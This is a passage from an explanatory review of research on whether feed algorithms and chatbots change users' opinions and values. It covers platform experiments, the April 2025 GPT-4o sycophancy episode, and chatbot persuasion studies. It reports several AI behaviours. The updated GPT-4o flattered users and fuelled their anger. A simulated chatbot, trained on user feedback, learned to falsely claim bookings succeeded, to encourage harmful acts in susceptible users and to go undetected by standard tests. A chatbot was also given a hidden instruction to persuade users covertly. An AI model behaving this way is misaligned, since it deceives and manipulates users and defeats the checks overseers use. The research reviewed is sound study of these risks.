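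For three days in the summer of 2024, the extension monitored feeds without changing them. Over the next seven days, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed for one group, which cut exposure by 91%, and added more of them for another, which raised exposure by 23%. Each group had its own control group with an unchanged feed. Participants then rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had seen less hostility were 2.1 points warmer than their controls, and those who had seen more were 2.5 points colder. The researchers compare the size of these changes to about three years of the long-run rise in hostility between American parties. Both results were only just statistically significant by the usual threshold.

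Most participants (74%) noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. People shown fewer hostile posts also reported about five points less anger while scrolling, and those shown more reported about five points more. The differences in emotion were no longer significant in the survey the day after the experiment. The researchers did not check whether the change in warmth lasted beyond that survey.

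This seems to conflict with the finding that switching on X's whole algorithm left affective polarisation unchanged. But the whole algorithm changes many things at once, such as showing more entertainment and less news, and some of the effects may cancel out. Piccardi and colleagues changed only one thing, possibly by more than X's own algorithm ever has. Their experiment is evidence that ranking can change how people feel about their opponents, while the 2023 experiment is evidence that X's ranking was not noticeably doing so at the time, compared with date order.

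Neither reducing nor increasing hostile posts significantly changed likes, reposts or time spent, although a larger study might have found small differences. If this result is correct, a platform could show far fewer hostile posts with little loss of engagement.

### YouTube

YouTube has a reputation for leading viewers towards extreme politics. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested this with 8,883 people on a website built to look like YouTube. In three of their four experiments, each person watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more from real YouTube recommendations. After each video, one version of the site offered two videos from each side of the debate, while the other offered three that agreed with the one just watched and one that didn't.

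The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Among conservatives, for example, the share of chosen videos that were liberal was 12 percentage points lower than with balanced recommendations. But people's opinions on the two policies hardly moved. The experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and most of the estimates were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions came from one of the minimum wage experiments, where slanted recommendations made conservatives more conservative by 0.03 and moderates who started with a conservative video more conservative by 0.05. For moderates, the first video, which participants did not choose, had a larger effect than the slant of the later recommendations.

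The fourth experiment showed people a fixed sequence of videos that either became steadily more extreme or did not. Overall, the researchers found that the recommendations did not substantially affect political attitudes. They also found little sign that videos become steadily more extreme on the real site, where extreme videos tended to lead to slightly more moderate ones.

The average session lasted 23 minutes, which is long for a persuasion experiment but short compared with a year of daily viewing. The study is therefore good evidence against rapid radicalisation of ordinary viewers, but it has little bearing on slow change. The researchers add that small groups of vulnerable people could still respond differently.

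In *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) report a longer experiment, which ran for four weeks on YouTube itself. They gave frequent users a browser extension and analysed 1,188 of them. For two weeks, one group's extension silently played a news video in a hidden tab every ten minutes, and YouTube's algorithm treated it as a video the user had watched. A second group got a banner explaining why news is worth watching.

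The banner had no detectable effect. In the group with the hidden videos, news changed as follows:

| Period | News as a share of recommendations | News as a share of videos watched |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1, before the change | 7.9% | 4.5% |
| Weeks 2 and 3, during it | 16.4% | 18.7% |
| Week 4, after it | 19.0% | 8.7% |

Misleading the algorithm about what people liked was more effective than asking them to watch something else. In week 4, after the hidden videos had stopped, people still watched about twice as much news as at the start. But YouTube was also recommending more than twice as much news, and people watched no more of it relative to what was recommended than they had in week 1. The larger supply alone could therefore explain the lasting increase, without any new taste for news. The extra news did not change people's political participation, their support for democratic norms,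 or how accurately they judged true and false claims.

Recommendations themselves can change back quickly. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2024) used automated accounts that first copied real people's viewing histories and then followed simple rules. Liu and colleagues report that YouTube's recommendations soon stopped reflecting an account's extremist history once the account switched to moderate videos. On X, by contrast, the feed's influence lasted because people had chosen to follow accounts.

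### A campaign that taught the recommender something

The incentive argument depends partly on retraining. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, observed what appears to be the effect of retraining at a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users.

In spring 2022 the platform wanted people to use it less at night, so it asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers to go to bed. For eight days, it ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. The boost stopped once a user received one reminder, so it changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos a typical user gets in a day. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

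The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. Use between 1 and 5 a.m. was 14.75% higher in the group with the boost, and total use was 2.18% higher. After the boost ended, total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks, and night use was still 3.6% higher after eight weeks. These intention-to-treat figures cover the whole group, but only 18% of it received a reminder. If the whole effect came through those people, the reminder, a single video of under 30 seconds, nearly doubled their night-time use.

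Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been underestimating some users' interest in celebrities because it rarely showed them celebrity videos and so had little data on how they would respond. The campaign forced it to show them one, users responded, and the system updated its predictions and recommended more entertainment of related kinds. Over the next eight weeks, games, anime and sports took up more of the feed, while books and current affairs took up less. The changes were small. Books, for instance, fell from about 1.26% of recommended videos to 1.23%, a relative drop of 2.4%.

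On this account, the system discovered an existing preference rather than creating one. Some evidence supports this. The categories that gained most in recommendations were those most closely associated with celebrity videos in people's earlier viewing. People also became a little more likely to watch recommended videos of almost every kind, whereas a new taste for celebrities should have made them more likely to watch those categories in particular. This suggests that the system had got better at choosing for them. They did not watch more live streams, which a different part of the app supplies.

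The researchers did not survey the users, though, and viewing records cannot fully separate a preference the system found from one it encouraged. The records also don't show whether people were glad to be watching at 3 a.m. The experiment does establish that a brief change to a feed can alter people's behaviour for weeks after the change ends. Retraining is the most likely reason, and if so, this is the best field evidence so far for that part of the incentive argument.

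### The ranking and the platform

All of these experiments compare one feed with another while participants keep using the platform, so they estimate the effect of the *ranking*. The effect of the *platform* also depends on what a person would do without it. If Dana's app had shown her the same resellers in date order, it might still have taken up her Thursday evenings and kept her away from the food bank.

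Experiments that pay people to leave a platform come closer to measuring this. Gauthier and colleagues cite two on Facebook. In the 2018 experiment, leaving reduced the researchers' measure of political polarisation, but much of that change came from a question about what news people had recently seen, and measures of their feelings towards the parties did not change significantly. In the other, before the 2020 election, leaving reduced reported votes for Trump relative to his opponent, but the result fell short of the standard the researchers had set in advance. Neither result can be attributed to the algorithm, because people who left also lost their friends' posts, the accounts they followed and the habit of checking.

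The effects of a feed's ranking are hard to separate completely from the effects of using the platform, because a more engaging ranking leads people to spend more time there. In the Meta experiment, people with a chronological feed used the platforms much less. An algorithm could therefore change someone partly by taking up their time, whatever content it shows them. The experiment's seven weeks were probably too short for a lost friendship or a dropped hobby to affect a person's priorities, and the surveys did not ask about either.

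Experiments on individuals also miss effects that reach everyone at once. If an algorithm rewards angry posts, people may learn to write more of them, as Milli and colleagues point out, and these then appear in chronological feeds too. Both groups in an experiment would see these posts, so comparing the groups would miss this part of the algorithm's influence. The comparison can also miss influence that spreads through friends and relatives, because participants whose own feeds became calmer still talked to people whose feeds had not.

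### Outside politics

Outside politics, ranking most clearly affects how people spend their time. The algorithm increased engagement on X, removing algorithmic ranking reduced time spent on Facebook and Instagram, and the sleep campaign kept some people up later. These habits can change without any change in values.

There is also evidence that feeds change which videos people watch, as with news on YouTube and the small shift towards games on the Chinese platform. The experiments did not test whether people came to want different things away from the screen. None of them measured tastes in clothes or other goods, ideas of what a body should look like, or what adolescents hope to become. We can't infer these effects from the political results, because an opinion on the minimum wage and a wish to be thin or rich could respond to a feed quite differently.

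The gap matters most for adolescents, whose values develop faster than adults' do. Piccardi et al., Milli et al. and Yu et al. all recruited only adults.

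## Are chatbots also rewarded for changing their users?

A feed learns mostly from clicks and viewing time, while a chatbot learns partly from people's ratings of its answers. A chatbot could therefore also raise its score in two ways, by serving people better or by making them easier to please. How much the second way would raise its score depends on who gives the ratings and when.

### How approval gets into a chatbot

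Companies build a chatbot from a large language model, which is software trained to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. They first train the model to imitate good answers. People then compare pairs of answers to the same question, and engineers use their choices to train a second model, called a preference model, to score answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. In a common design, a one-point lead means that people would pick the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. The chatbot then writes many answers, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to produce the kinds that score highly.

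Suppose Dana asks a chatbot whether she should give up teaching for her shop. The chatbot could praise her courage, or it could ask how many months of rent she has saved. If raters tend to choose the praise, the chatbot will give more praise to Dana and to anyone else who asks a similar question.

Approval also counts when a chatbot is tested before release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tests a new version of ChatGPT. Staff run it on fixed sets of test questions, experts chat with it, and then a small number of users try it in an A/B test. The company looks at these users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side, and how they use the product.

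All this rewards a chatbot for pleasing people, but whether it also rewards changing them depends on how the chatbot is evaluated. A paid rater's score for an answer is the same whatever happens to the user afterwards, so training on that score doesn't reward changing the user. If users rate answers themselves, an answer can get a higher rating by changing their mood or beliefs before they rate it. If the company keeps whichever version brings the most people back after three months, it can also reward slower changes that make people return, such as coming to prefer the chatbot's advice to a sister's.

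### What differs from a feed

A feed can only show Dana videos that already exist, but a chatbot writes its answer on the spot and can fit it to what she has just revealed about herself. It can also give reasons and answer her objections to them.

Companies also train chatbots on written principles, such as Anthropic's constitution for its chatbot Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. One use of these documents is to generate training examples. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, write that training has moved well beyond human feedback, although feedback remains central. A principle that discourages flattery can offset ratings that favour it, but only if the principle has enough weight in the final reward.

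### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI was concerned enough to change the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

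The update combined several changes, including fresher data and new uses of user feedback and of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user beyond what the facts support.

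OpenAI did not give the weights, but invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If users' ratings make up 40% of the reward, the candid answer gets 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68 and the flattering one gets 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72, so training would favour the flattering answer even though the main signal scores it lower.

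The checks before release did not prevent this. The new version did well on the test questions, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in the A/B test liked it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

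This is unusually direct evidence that user approval can push a widely used chatbot in a direction its maker does not want. But it is the company's own early assessment, and neither account includes a test that separates the effect of the new ratings from that of the other changes. The episode shows a chatbot pleasing people as they already were, and OpenAI did not report whether the update changed users' minds about anything.

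OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good, and to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. These changes should reduce flattery that people later see through. They don't help with someone like Bob, who objected to conspiracy videos until he had seen one, because he is already satisfied by the time anyone asks.

### A simulation with susceptible users

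Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a chatbot is rewarded only for user approval. The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to be safe. The researchers used other language models to simulate the users and their feedback. They trained the chatbot on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, collected new ones and repeated the process until approval stopped rising.

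| Setting | The simulated user's situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Wants to do something harmful, such as abuse drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool has failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time | Leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
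| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the therapy and politics settings, the chatbot mostly went along with what users already wanted or believed. Only the advice setting clearly rewarded changing the user. Users who took the harmful step had a good experience at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the chatbot earned higher ratings by swaying their decision. Williams and colleagues admit that this setup is unrealistic, and deciding to try smoking is in any case not a change of values.

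In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2% of users susceptible, meaning that these users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else, because treating the two groups differently gets more approval. Suppose 98 of 100 users approve only of sound advice and two approve only of encouragement. Giving everyone sound advice gets 98 thumbs-up and encouraging everyone gets two, but a chatbot that can tell the groups apart gets all 100. The background information about susceptible users hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without such an explicit hint.

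Ratings from paid raters carry less of this risk because the chatbot normally has no information about who will rate it, so it can learn only what pleases raters on average. A user's own messages, however, can reveal what will please that user.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often missed the problem, and showed no difference when only 2% of users were susceptible. Adding safety examples improved test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying, but it learned to steer people away from booking instead. When the researchers let a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the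 user.

These were small models from 2024, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and no real people took part. Commercial training mixes many rewards, so its effects could be much milder. The researchers also tried to optimise over conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to increase the harm, so the study provides little evidence about influence that builds up over weeks. Its most useful lesson is that a chatbot that misbehaved with one user in fifty could go unnoticed for much longer than GPT-4o's flattery, which was so obvious that OpenAI noticed it within days.

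### What 1.5 million conversations contain

Sharma and colleagues looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million real conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site, dated 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. The team used a tool that lets language models classify and summarise chats so that researchers do not have to read them. The models rated each relevant conversation from "none" to "severe" on its potential for three kinds of distortion.

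| Kind of distortion | What could happen | Example of severe potential |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The user comes to believe something false | The chatbot confirms a delusion about a government plot |
| Value judgment distortion | The user leaves moral judgements, or the question of what matters, to the chatbot, and its values override the user's own | The user trusts only the chatbot's ethical guidance |
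| Action distortion | The user hands over actions or decisions that involve their values, and the results do not fit those values | The user lets the chatbot make many decisions in different parts of life |

The researchers take their idea of values from Schwartz, so value judgment distortion is closely related to value change. But a person can make a judgment that doesn't fit their values without those values changing. If Dana drops a friend because a chatbot calls the friend toxic, she has let the chatbot decide what loyalty requires, but she may care about loyalty as much as before.

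Severe potential was rare. The most common kind was severe potential for reality distortion, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Each of the other two kinds appeared in more than one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in personal conversations than in those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. The rate was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, about 5% for health and wellness, about 5% for society and culture, and below 1% for software development.

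In conversations with moderate or severe potential for value judgment distortion, the chatbot most often judged someone's character or told the user what to do. Users almost always asked it to, and they rarely disagreed with its answer. For example, the chatbot might call a partner manipulative and say the user must leave, without asking what the user considered acceptable in a relationship.

About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Potential for distortion was more common when users were vulnerable or depended heavily on the chatbot. But people in a crisis may ask for more guidance, so this doesn't mean that Claude singles such users out, as the simulated chatbot did.

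### Potential and actual harm

Sharma and colleagues explain the potential for disempowerment by comparing a chatbot to a doctor. A doctor controls access to medicines and shapes how patients understand their health, so every appointment has some potential to disempower the patient. Whether it does depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient sees as their best interest. Similarly, a person can ask a chatbot for a verdict, get one they would have reached anyway and lose nothing, so the 8% figure is not a rate of harm.

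The researchers also looked for signs of actual distortion, such as regret or actions based on a false belief. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages drafted by the chatbot and then regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found no cases of actual value judgment distortion in the December sample.

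That zero is weak evidence that none occurred. The method covers one conversation at a time and depends on users mentioning the problem before the conversation ends. Someone who has gradually adopted a chatbot's view of right and wrong has no reason to complain about it. The severity ratings are also rough. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so the model could still have confused mild cases with moderate ones.

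### Do people approve of it?

To study approval, Sharma and colleagues used a separate dataset of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which the user seemed to have actually adopted a false belief. Approval was well below average in conversations with signs of actual value judgment or action distortion, which often included regret. People seem to give these conversations lower ratings once they notice that something has gone wrong, so a rating given earlier would not reflect the problem.

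The researchers then tested whether training with a preference model would push a chatbot towards the disempowering answers that users seemed to like. They invented 360 conversations that invited such answers and generated 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used a preference model, which Anthropic had trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, to pick the best answer from larger and larger sets. Picking from more answers imitates stronger training. The share of disempowering answers among the picks barely changed as the sets grew, so the preference model did not favour them, but it did not discourage them either. The judge that labelled the answers was inconsistent, so the true effect may be even smaller than measured.

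One explanation for the high ratings is that people judge a conversation by how it feels at the time and overlook the harm it does later. Sharma and colleagues, who don't regard deference as harmful in itself, suggest that people may instead have a robust desire to defer. A man going through a divorce may want someone to tell him what to write to his wife, and he may still be glad of the advice a year later. The ratings don't show which explanation is right, because users rated whole conversations and never saw what a less directive chatbot would have written.

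Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose during 2025, most sharply around June, but stayed below 10%. No one has established why. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the increase took several months. People talked more about high-risk subjects, but the rate also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or the people who leave ratings may have changed. For instance, if chatbots made fewer basic errors, fewer people would leave ratings to complain about them, and personal conversations would make up more of the sample.

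### What companies say they optimise for

According to OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company does not measure success by time spent or clicks, but it does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. It also expects that people will subscribe if ChatGPT helps them. The company planned to have ChatGPT stop directly answering questions such as whether to leave a boyfriend, and instead help users think the decision through. This change would address the conversations most prone to value judgment distortion.

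In March 2026, an interviewer in BG2Pod's *ChatGPT* (2026) asked Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, to divide 100 points among the measures he watches. He said he would put all of them on long-term retention. In his view, ChatGPT is solving the problems of people who still come back after three months. He added that model updates based on user feedback have a visible effect on retention.

Retention is a better measure than a thumbs-up in one respect, because users may leave if advice that feels good today goes badly next week. But people also return to a chatbot because they have stopped trusting their own judgement or stopped ringing their friends, and retention figures count them the same as other returning users. Three months is long enough for such changes to happen. Turley described retention as a way to judge the product, not as a reward in training. As with feeds, though, a company that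 keeps the versions with the best retention can select for changes in its users that nobody intended.

A company that charges a flat subscription fee needs subscribers to stay, but it doesn't need them to have long conversations. Someone who asks one question a week pays as much as someone who chats every night, and costs less to serve. With advertising, each extra conversation with a free user is a chance to earn money. In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called ads a "last resort" and said they "fundamentally misalign" users' incentives with the company's, but OpenAI later decided to introduce them (Tubefilter, 2026).

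OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced tests of ads in the United States on the free version and the $8-a-month Go subscription. More expensive subscriptions stayed ad-free. The company promised to keep ads separate from answers, not to let ads influence answers, and not to optimise for time spent. In March it reported that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few users dismissed them, but it did not publish the measures in that update.

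Advertising has since grown quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that ad sales were running at $1 billion a year in August and that more than a billion people were using ChatGPT each week. By October the ads were running in 83 countries and had more than 100,000 advertisers, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. Sales were running at $2 billion a year before the holiday season and $3 billion just after Cyber Monday on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

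Advertisers can pay for views, but in most campaigns they now pay by the click or aim for outcomes such as a purchase. This gives the ad system a direct incentive to change preferences as advertising ordinarily does, for example by making Dana want a label printer. It chooses ads using the current conversation and, where settings allow, data from her other use of ChatGPT. If OpenAI keeps its promise, none of this affects the reward that shapes the answers, but OpenAI would still earn more from the free version if people used it more.

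Anthropic has rejected ads. *Claude is a space to think* argues that even clearly separate ads would create an incentive to get people to use Claude longer and more often, when the most useful conversation might be a short one. Anthropic was also promoting its product against a rival, and it left open the possibility of allowing ads later. It makes money from business contracts and subscriptions, so it also benefits when customers come back.

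These incentives matter more as people tell chatbots more about their private lives. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, October 2026) reported OpenAI data showing that work had fallen from 51.6% to 32.2% of consumer requests and that advice had overtaken writing. Outsiders have few ways to check whether revenue affects that advice. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, proposes regular independent audits and a strict separation between the teams that optimise ads and those that shape the model's behaviour.

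## Can an ordinary conversation with a chatbot shift values, and does the shift last?

The results of three experiments from 2026 seem to conflict. In one, five-minute chats with a chatbot changed people's moral judgements for at least two weeks. In another, chats of about ten minutes changed people's priorities, but the change was gone by the next task. In the third, a chatbot argued covertly for eight weeks and hardly changed anyone's mind. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the researchers told each chatbot to do and what they measured afterwards.

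### A chatbot told to change moral judgements

For *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 young adults through the University of Hong Kong. Each participant read eight short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, and rated how immoral each one was from 1 to 9. After each rating, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes, then rated the same scenario again. In four of the conversations, the chatbot discussed the scenario and tried to change the rating. In the other four, it chatted about something neutral, such as cats and dogs. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all the scenarios again.

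The researchers instructed the persuading chatbot to present itself as neutral and to work mainly through questions. If someone's first rating was above 5, it brought up mitigating factors, such as pressure on the manager. If the rating was below 5, it brought up possible harm and the duties of the role. These are the average ratings of the 26 people whom it pushed in both directions, on different scenarios:

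| What the chatbot did | First rating | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Talked about something else | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Among all 47 people, the shift towards leniency was slightly larger, from 7.48 to 6.81.

The design has a weakness, because the first rating decided which way the chatbot argued. If a woman's rating of the manager varies between 6 and 8 from day to day and she says 8 today, her next rating will probably be lower even if nobody talks to her. Low ratings tend to rise for the same reason. This effect, called regression to the mean, would look like persuasion here because the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale. The steady average for the neutral chats does not rule it out, because falls in high ratings and rises in low ones could cancel out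 in that average.

Teng and colleagues therefore split the neutral-chat scenarios by first rating. Straight after the conversations, ratings had changed significantly only for scenarios the chatbot had argued about, so the immediate effect looks real. The two-week result is less certain, because by then high ratings in the neutral condition had also fallen without any argument. The best test would compare the change from first rating to last with the same change in neutral-chat scenarios that started equally high or low. The researchers' check on the follow-up instead started from the ratings given just after the chat.

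Even if the effect lasted, the chatbot changed judgements of particular scenarios, which are closer to attitudes than to values. Someone could come to see the manager's favouritism as less wrong and still care as much about fairness. The chatbot often pushed the same person towards leniency on one scenario and strictness on another, so it was not promoting any general standard. Participants' views on how much punishment people deserved also changed little and inconsistently.

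In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of regression by choosing at random which direction to push each of 124 people. One version of GPT-4o reasoned from moral rules, such as never intentionally harming an innocent person, and the other from whatever would produce the best results overall. Participants discussed 20 dilemmas with their assigned version, in about 49 exchanges each. A harmful act did more good than harm in only half of the dilemmas. The researchers compared people's answers to the two kinds of dilemma to score their attachment to rules separately from their concern for outcomes.

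After the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 SD in their attachment to rules and by 0.98 SD in their concern for outcomes, with each group closer to the position its chatbot had argued for. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73 SD. Regression to the mean would affect both groups alike, so these differences are better evidence that a chatbot's moral arguments can still have an effect after two weeks. But the follow-up used the same 20 dilemmas, so people may have remembered their answers.

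In a second experiment, 274 people then rated 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not discussed. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the rule-based chatbot, by strengthening people's attachment to rules, reduced agreement with ten of them, including legal abortion, compulsory vaccination and restrictions on guns. The outcome-based chatbot had no such effect. Because the effect extended to undiscussed topics, it is closer to a change in values than a changed view of a single scenario would be. But the estimate is indirect and assumes that nothing else explains why people more attached to rules liked the policies less. The researchers did not check whether the policy views lasted.

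### A chatbot told not to recommend anything

Rahman and colleagues tested something closer to everyday use than a chatbot secretly instructed to change people's morals. Their 200 American participants wrote advice on three real dilemmas from online forums, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when one's partner likes the current one. After each dilemma, they answered a different third of Schwartz's values questionnaire. Only the second dilemma involved AI: 150 participants discussed it with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash, and the other 50 read a fixed text written by AI. The researchers told all three models to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend an action or argue for any value.

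Before the conversations, people in all the groups gave slightly more weight to social values than to personal ones. Afterwards, those who had talked with a chatbot leaned slightly the other way. Compared with the readers, they moved towards personal values by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 SD, depending on the model. Most of this shift was in self-enhancement values, which include achievement and power. In their uncorrected answers, concern for others barely fell, so the main change was that they rated success more highly.

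The shift did not last through the session. After the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the differences from the readers were between −0.06 and +0.08 points. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.37 points or more between two groups, so it could have missed a small remaining shift.

The control group makes several explanations unlikely. The readers had the same dilemmas, wrote advice, answered the same questions and saw text from something labelled as an AI assistant, so none of these can account for the difference. Other explanations remain open:

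- The conversations took about 3.7 minutes longer than the reading and required more active thought. Either might have caused the shift.
- The fixed text only restated considerations already in the dilemma, while a live chatbot could introduce new ones.
- Nobody discussed the dilemma with another person. A friend might have had the same effect.

All three models moved people in the same direction. Rahman and colleagues suspect this is because commercial chatbots share a Western outlook that favours autonomy and achievement, but they did not test this. Each dilemma in their experiment set someone's own plans against a partner or family. Talking about a different kind of conflict, such as one between honesty and kindness, might have moved other values.

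*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that spoken conversations with a language model shifted people's opinions even when the model had no instructions to persuade. The shift was larger among people who disagreed with the model at the start.

### Why one change lasted longer than another

The chatbots in the Hong Kong and GPT-4o experiments gave people reasons to judge a case a certain way, and the researchers later asked about the same cases, so people could remember a reason or just their last answer. Rahman and colleagues' chatbots offered no verdict to remember. Participants in that study then moved on to a new dilemma and answered questions about general priorities, so an effect would have had to carry over to a different subject.

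The results are therefore compatible. A conversation can affect someone's judgement of a particular case for weeks, and it can change the general priorities they report for a few minutes. None of these experiments found a lasting change in general priorities, but none had a chatbot argue openly for a value and then gave people a general values questionnaire weeks later.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

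People can talk to a chatbot every day, so weak effects from each conversation might add up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot service to test this. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to it. Then 3,160 of them entered an eight-week experiment, which paid them for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

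The researchers gave the chatbot used by 1,422 people a hidden instruction to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It could raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally. If Dana had opposed basic income and asked this chatbot how to budget for slow months in her shop, it might have added that such a payment would help people with uneven earnings. Everyone else used the same chatbot without the instruction. The researchers assigned 632 of them to have one conversation during the final survey in which a chatbot openly argued against their view. About four fifths of the 632 took that survey.

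The researchers chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm views about it and partly because it connects naturally with work and money. Even so, eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations (plausible range about zero to 0.069). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have changed the result by 21 percentage points, and the covert chatbot by about 1 point, which is indistinguishable from zero.

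The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the topic of basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to every user's daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page, and the share rose to 60% by the end. Overall, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

### Persuasive power and delivery

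Persuasive power is how much a conversation changes the person who has it, and delivery is how many people have such a conversation and how often. Velez and colleagues, drawing on *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), describe persuasion as requiring people both to receive a message and to accept it. An experiment that pays every participant to discuss basic income ensures that they all receive the message, so it measures persuasive power but not delivery.

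The 0.034 SD is an intention-to-treat effect, so it includes the 40% of the covert group who never encountered the topic. Dividing it by 0.60 gives an average effect of about 0.06 SD among the 60% who did (0.034 ÷ 0.60 = 0.057). This assumes that the hidden instruction had no effect on the other 40%, which would be wrong if, for example, the instruction also changed how the chatbot talked about money in general.

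Velez and colleagues' own estimate is 0.068 SD. They counted only people with whom the chatbot had argued its assigned side, and the instruction raised the share of such people by 51 percentage points. They make the same kind of assumption, and also assume that the instruction never stopped the chatbot from arguing that side.

Both figures are far below 0.36, so the topic's rarity explains only part of the gap. The researchers estimate that the open conversation was about ten times as effective because it reached about twice as many people and moved each of them about five times as far.

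In a separate test with online survey-takers, open conversations with the same two models moved opinions on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 SD. But the covert remarks were much shorter, with a median of 54 words naming basic income per conversation, against 212 in the open ones. They were also often weeks old by the final survey, while people in the open condition gave their opinions right after the conversation. Among people whose chats had offered an opening for the topic in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect was 0.14 SD per person reached. This suggests that the effect fades, though these people were not a random group.

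Repetition did not seem to strengthen the effect. The researchers used each person's earlier chats to predict how many openings the chatbot would have to argue its position. The third of participants with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 conversations in which it did so, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. Weekly surveys also showed no clear sign that the effect was building up. Because people had so few of these conversations, the results are weak evidence about someone who discusses the same subject every evening.

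A company could instruct its chatbot to argue more often or at greater length, but users might notice. Even with these brief remarks, people in the covert group were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased (0.12 SD) and slightly less willing to keep using it (0.11 SD), though their actual use did not fall measurably during the eight weeks.

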